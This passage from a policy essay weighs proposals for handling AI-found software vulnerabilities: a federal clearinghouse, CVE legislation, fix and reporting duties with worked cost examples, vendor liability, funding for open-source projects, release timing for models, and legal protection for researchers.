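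curl's maintainers rejected most of the Anthropic reports they ruled on, largely because of how people use the program, which supports the reachability proposal. A finder that had to explain how an attacker would reach each bug might have dropped many of them, or filed them as ordinary bugs.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosure and runs the consultancy Luta Security, argues in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that priorities depend on the organisation, so no single patching order is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A finder can still state the settings under which a flaw is reachable and let each user compare them with their own. CVE Numbering Authorities could enforce this by returning reports that omit those settings. Information on working attacks should stay private until a fix is out, since it would also help attackers choose targets.

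### A central place to report

The federal clearinghouse Gold Eagle already exists, and the debate is about what it should become. White House (2026) says it stems from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, and describes it as a way to reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders prioritised information. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that it involves no mandatory reporting or licensing. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that it does not replace ordinary disclosure programmes or incident reporting.

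Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon runs for CERT/CC. Software sorts them, and CERT/CC then decides which ones to coordinate. The main attraction is that a clearinghouse can remove duplicates. In the earlier example, 50 companies scanned the same libraries and sent each maintainer 400 reports about eight flaws. If all 50 had used one clearinghouse, it could have sent each maintainer eight reports.

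But Gold Eagle can do this only for finders who take part. Moussouris told Geller that researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. She also thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. If a finder's 30-day disclosure window started when the report was submitted, a three-week wait would leave the maintainer nine days.

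Other experts doubt the need for it. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, told Geller that the private sector is doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA instead. Three industry schemes started around the same time as Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Dan Lorenc, who leads Chainguard, hopes they will work together, and sees a central body as the place to go when a flaw needs national coordination. That seems the most realistic role for a central body, because governments had to prepare for PHP2Shell, but a maintainer can handle a minor bug in a small library alone.

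CSIS wants the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse and would move further towards compulsion, arguing that Congress should "require or at least strongly incentivize comprehensive diagnosis" of government and civilian networks. A duty to look for flaws avoids a problem with a duty to report known flaws, which rewards people for not looking. By itself, it would add findings without adding anyone to fix them, so it depends on the funding CSIS also requests to help open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities with repairs.

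FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from another Washington think tank, relies on encouraging companies to share what they find. It warns that companies will hold back findings if sharing them could bring lawsuits, antitrust trouble or embarrassment, and asks Congress for safe harbours like those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Those protections would probably remove one obstacle but not produce many reports by themselves, as the decline of CISA's automated sharing service suggests.

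Based on the audit model, a reporting requirement from Congress would probably work only for the few large finders whose records an inspector could check.

### Thieves and spies

A body that receives every report holds a list of unfixed flaws that attackers could use. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when a single break-in would yield a "bug jackpot". CERT/CC has held unpublished reports for decades, though far fewer than such a body would, and a hacker intercepted some of its documents in 2003.

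Suppose 1,000 projects each have ten unfixed flaws, and each project has a 1% chance per year of having its list stolen. Thieves would get 100 flaws a year on average. A central store would add to this risk because the projects would still keep their own lists. If the store held all 10,000 flaws and had the same 1% chance of theft, it would double the expected loss. If it attracted enough effort from thieves to raise that chance to 5%, it would add 500 flaws a year to the expected loss.

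The average also doesn't show that the damage would come all at once. In 19 years out of 20 nothing happens, and in the other year thieves get all 10,000 flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham found that publication does more harm when many flaws come out together, which suggests that one large theft would be worse than the same number of flaws leaking a few at a time.

FDD proposes building the platform with strict access controls, continuous monitoring and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Moussouris recommends the same and tells operators to plan for a breach anyway. She writes that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, left the keys to some of its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. CSIS also mentions reports that Mythos was able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within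 hours.

Storing less information is better protection for a clearinghouse than guarding it well. The clearinghouse could delete the technical details once the maintainer has them, and keep only the product's name, the severity and the expected date of a fix. If this cut the detailed reports in the example from 10,000 to 1,000 at any time, a 5% chance of theft would add 50 flaws a year on average instead of 500. The clearinghouse would be less able to recognise duplicates, though keeping a short description of where each flaw lies might be enough for that.

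Private companies already hold stores of unreported flaws, which critics of a central store sometimes overlook. Anthropic has tens of thousands of unreported candidates, and OpenAI presumably has its own. A reporting duty would create a second copy of findings that a thief could already steal from a private company. It would also shorten the time those findings go unfixed if the authority passed them on faster than the finder would have.

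The other worry is that the government itself will use the flaws. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse's members include the director of the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, 2026). An agency that handles reports can benefit just by being slow to pass them on.

Rapid7 wants the government to update the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. A more direct safeguard would be a law that keeps flaws submitted to the clearinghouse by private finders out of that process and requires the clearinghouse to notify the maintainer within a day or two. Intelligence agencies could object that they may already know of a flaw when a report arrives, so a strict ban would make them give up flaws they had found themselves.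 The law could exempt flaws that an agency had on record before the report, although outsiders would have to trust an inspector to check the dates.

A finder can also protect itself by writing to the maintainer first and copying the authority. The government then gains little from delay because the repair is already under way. This protection is much weaker under a system like China's, where the ministry's two-day reporting deadline falls before any repair could realistically be finished.

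### A legal basis for the CVE catalogue

The proposal closest to becoming law is Amendment 812 to the annual defence bill, which concerns the public catalogue of flaws. Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides introduced it because the catalogue's contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026).

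Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member since 2017, describes the amendment in a post for runZero (2026). CISA now funds the CVE programme, the non-profit MITRE operates it, and a volunteer board guides it. The amendment would put CISA in charge by law and shrink the board from 21 full members and three liaisons to at most 15 people. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, initially including at least five from the present board, and could remove a member only for causes such as neglect of duty. Congress's funding for the programme would no longer expire at the end of each year, and CISA and NIST would have to write a ten-year plan to modernise the catalogue and its companion database.

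These duties fall on two agencies, so the amendment would not require any finder or vendor to report anything. It could still make other rules work better, because a duty to tell the public is of little use without a catalogue that can number flaws promptly. But Beardsley notes that the modernisation plan does not really cover the volume of reports that AI can produce, and he doubts that such problems should wait for a ten-year plan.

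He also worries that explicit American control of the catalogue might lead other countries to build their own. One flaw could then have several numbers, the confusion the CVE programme was created to end. But he points out that foreign governments cooperate happily with American weather and space agencies.

The amendment's prospects are uncertain. On 30 June the House voted down the rule for debating the defence bill, but it passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Beardsley found no mention of CVE in the Senate's version, so the amendment would have to survive negotiations between the two chambers even if the House kept it. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helps oversee the catalogue, told a conference panel that defining the programme's importance in legislation seemed in general "a very helpful thing" (Government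 Executive 2026).

CISA has gone ahead with its own changes to the CVE programme, including a new framework in November, which *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examines from the point of view of businesses. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts had doubts about CISA's September plan for better data. They pointed out that CISA had not dealt with the identifiers that link a flaw to particular software, or released the baseline figures that would show whether the data improved.

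### Publishing totals

Rapid7 wants AI developers to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form, meet strict data standards when they publish claims about them, and get independent verification before widening access to a model. Companies like Rapid7 would be natural candidates to be paid to do the verification, but the idea is sound. Standard definitions might have prevented the dispute over how many fixes Anthropic's scans had produced.

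Moussouris thinks any new programme should measure the share of flaws fixed, the time to a patch and how often bugs return, before and after it starts. In her July post, she complained that the count on Anthropic's dashboard had stayed at 27 fixed bugs since 22 May. Anthropic has since updated the dashboard, but it publishes it voluntarily and can stop at any time.

A law could require every developer above a certain size to publish its counts of findings, reports and fixes each quarter, using common definitions. The counts would be due on fixed dates, so no one would have to decide when a finding becomes a flaw to know when the duty applies. An inspector could check the totals against the developer's records, and a ledger of hashes would show whether anyone had altered entries later. If each quarterly report took $4,000 of staff time, one report would cost Anthropic less than a dollar for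 each flaw it has reported so far.

The same duty would be more useful for proprietary vendors, because outsiders can't reconstruct their totals. Reporting the share of flaws repaired within 90 days, instead of the number found, would avoid penalising the vendors that search hardest.

### Making finders supply the fix

A finder that can produce thousands of reports could be required to include a fix with each one. The pilot by GitHub and Microsoft suggests that this obligation would help maintainers more than any other. But it is also the one most likely to discourage finders from looking for flaws.

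Suppose a scan costs $2,000 and finds ten flaws. Each flaw is worth $600 to the finder in rewards, publicity or new clients, and costs the finder $300 to verify. The finder receives $6,000, spends $5,000 and gains $1,000. The table shows how different rules change that gain.

| Rule | Extra cost or payment | Finder's result |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | None | $1,000 gain |
| Report each flaw to an authority | $40 of paperwork per flaw | $600 gain |
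| Supply a fix for the four most serious flaws | $150 per fix | $400 gain |
| Supply a fix for all ten | $150 per fix | $500 loss |
| Supply a fix for all ten, with public support | $150 per fix, less a $100 payment | $500 gain |

Scanning stops being worthwhile for the finder once the duties cost more than $100 per flaw. Paperwork costs well under $100, but a full repair costs more. A public payment of $100 per flaw makes scanning worthwhile again, and the public gets ten flaws found, verified and repaired for $1,000.

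A repair duty would discourage new scans much more than reports from completed ones. Once a finder has spent the $2,000 on a scan, each flaw still brings in $600 and costs $450 to verify and fix, so finishing the job is profitable. The duty would therefore probably not make Anthropic abandon its existing backlog. But a new scan would have to yield 14 flaws to pay for itself, up from seven without the duty. Finders would keep scanning neglected code, where flaws are plentiful, and stop rescanning code that others have already searched.

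Cheaper scans weaken the deterrent. If the scan fee were $315, as in the Contrast Security example that Stenberg quoted, a finder would earn $1,185 from the ten flaws even with the full repair duty. Verification and repair would then make up nearly all the cost, which favours finders with their own models and staff over students and small firms.

The public payment needs careful design, because curl's experience suggests that paying for reports attracts worthless ones. Paying only when the maintainer accepts the fix would prevent that, but the finder would bear the risk that nobody responds. If maintainers accept half the fixes, the finder in the example breaks even. If they accept 14%, the share of projects that acted on the reports in *Eradicating the Unseen*, the finder loses $360. It might be fairer to pay when an independent reviewer approves the fix, whether or not the project has merged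 it.

At $150, the fix is also likely to be drafted by AI. David Wheeler, writing for the open-source security industry foundation OpenSSF (2026), warns that AI patches often treat a symptom and leave the cause, break neighbouring features or introduce new weaknesses. He recommends automated tests and human review of every patch before merging. A law that required a fix without specifying its quality would therefore give maintainers a patch to check as well as a report. It would be better to require a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, which a maintainer can run in minutes.

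### Liability for commercial vendors

The repair duty makes little sense for proprietary software, because an outside finder usually can't see the source code. Proposals for commercial products place the burden on the vendor instead. Moussouris asks governments to consider software liability laws and other organisations to write liability into their purchasing contracts. The *Call to Action* on the campaign site Zero Day Clock compares monthly software updates to car brakes, arguing that nobody blames a driver for failing to install a brake patch.

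Under a liability law, a customer harmed by a flaw could sue the vendor. If the law raised the vendor's share of users' losses from a quarter to half in the earlier planner example, the vendor would patch in about 57 days instead of 80, without anyone having to threaten users with publication.

The car comparison is weaker than it looks because brakes fail through wear or bad design, while software usually fails because a criminal attacks it. The customer may also have ignored the fix for months, so courts would have to divide the blame. Customers would struggle to prove which flaw an intruder used, and small vendors could face claims far larger than their revenue.

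The law's effect on scanning would depend on its wording. As with reporting duties, a rule that covered only flaws vendors already knew about would discourage them from scanning. Liability for flaws that a reasonable search would have found would encourage scanning, and that standard would rise as AI tools improve. Legislators could also reduce liability for vendors that scan regularly and fix serious flaws promptly, much as breach laws exempted encrypted data.

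### Money for volunteer projects

Volunteers have no revenue for a court to take, and liability would lead people to stop publishing free code, so the proposals for open-source software focus on paying for repairs. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers directly and to make companies spend a percentage of their closed-source profits on the open-source libraries they use. She thinks voluntary investment has clearly not been enough. libxml2 appears to have received $11,000, which supports her view.

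The payments could be small relative to the companies' profits. A firm with $100 billion in annual profit that paid 0.1% of it would provide $100 million, enough for 500 developers at $200,000 each. Companies would owe the money only when they made a profit, and a tax authority could collect it. Deciding which projects receive it would be harder. The component lists that the EU will require from manufacturers could show which libraries appear in the most products, but a widely used library may need less work than an obscure one with many vulnerabilities.

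*Operation Patchlight*, Brundage's plan for the Institute for Progress think tank, proposes $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry, though Brundage acknowledges that the amount could be larger or smaller. Part of it would fund groups that find and patch flaws in open-source code, and AI developers would receive incentives to give defenders early access to new models. Even the full sum would not guarantee that maintainers have time, since some are volunteers who have other jobs and do not want another. Money would help those projects mainly by paying someone else to check reports, as Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel has asked.

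Funding is also easier to misdirect than a legal duty. Grants could pay for more scanning, which produces impressive numbers. Paying for accepted fixes and hours of review would direct the money to the work that is in short supply.

### Timing the release of a model

Some proposals would control when a capable model becomes public, to give defenders time before attackers have the same tool. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, calls its version "Responsible Advanced Access" and models it on coordinated disclosure. CSIS supports the 30-day review of new models before release that the June executive order describes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), announced by the German research centre CISPA, models release timing as a Stackelberg game, in which the AI developer first commits to a release window and the other players respond. The paper focuses on timing because existing safety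 frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when.

Such a duty would clearly fall on the developer, since only the developer can withhold its model. How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. In the earlier example of a project with forty flaws and a maintainer who fixes ten a month, a one-month head start would leave thirty flaws open on the day of release. Fixing all forty would take four months. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) argues that the new models have sped up discovery but not repair, so a longer window would achieve little unless somebody paid for repairs during it.

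Competitors also limit the head start. The same article describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as close to matching the closed ones. If a developer waits four months, attackers may have an equivalent model after two.

The US government has already shown that it can enforce a stricter rule. *Policy Pulse* reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, because of a narrow way around their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. This sanction is more severe than any fine in the proposals, but it hurts the defenders that a disclosure rule is meant to help.

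### Attackers follow no reporting rule

Any of these duties would affect only people who obey the law. A reporting law would not have affected the criminals Google (2026) described to a House subcommittee in June, who had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw and build an attack on it. They planned to use the attack on a mass scale. Google said it was the only confirmed case it had seen.

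A reporting duty can hinder even attackers who ignore it, because it can speed up honest finders' reports, and attackers also lose the use of any flaw that defenders find and fix. In this case, Google's analysts noticed the campaign, told the vendor and helped it release a patch before the mass attack.

The objection has more force when a duty reduces the number of honest scans. In the earlier example from Gal-Or and colleagues' model, 30 ethical hackers beat 20 malicious ones to a severe flaw 60% of the time. If new obligations halved the ethical hackers' ratio of reward to cost, each would put in half the effort, and their chance of finding the flaw first would fall to about 43%. The repair duty in the deterrence example could discourage small finders in this way, but a quarterly count of findings almost certainly would not.

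### Legal protection for good-faith finders

People who look for flaws still face legal risks, and a law that added duties without reducing those risks would give them more reason to stay silent. Someone who downloads open-source code and scans it on their own computer faces little legal risk, but someone who probes a company's live website, or breaks the copy protection on a commercial product to study it, may be prosecuted or sued, even if they report what they find.

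The United States only partly protects good-faith security researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't prevent companies from suing. Copyright law forbids breaking digital locks, with an exemption for good-faith research that the Copyright Office reconsiders every three years. According to the two issues of *Policy Pulse*, petitions to renew or widen the exemption were due by 24 August 2026, and the decision will cover 2027 to 2030. The June issue found no new bill that week to reform the main computer-crime law.

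Some European countries are moving towards permanent rules. Latvia consulted until 28 August on an amendment that would set legal conditions for good-faith research. But since 18 August, an EU regulation has let judicial authorities demand electronic evidence directly from service providers in other member states, and *Policy Pulse* warns that a flaw report could end up in a criminal case. The regulation gives researchers no specific protection.

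Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers a useful model, although it deals with failures in AI systems, such as harmful advice, rather than software vulnerabilities. It recommends a checklist for outside evaluators, legal protection and rewards for those who follow it, and a central body that sends each report to everyone it concerns. A law on software flaws could similarly protect finders from prosecution and lawsuits if they avoid damaging systems, take no more data than they need and tell the vendor promptly.

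Large companies need a different kind of protection, because their main worry is being sued over information they share. The Wiley alert advises those considering Gold Eagle to start with the 2015 information-sharing Act and to rely on contracts where the Act may not apply. Industry groups want Congress to extend the Act's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Renewing the Act would not help independent researchers, because it covers sharing a flaw but does not authorise anyone to test somebody else's system.

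Legal immunity for researchers could also help enforce reporting. A regulator can rarely prove that an individual withheld a flaw, so threatening individuals with fines achieves little. If immunity depends on having reported the flaw, the researcher has to produce the report to claim it, and the regulator doesn't have to investigate. Researchers who scan only open-source code need no immunity, so this incentive would work best for proprietary products and online services.
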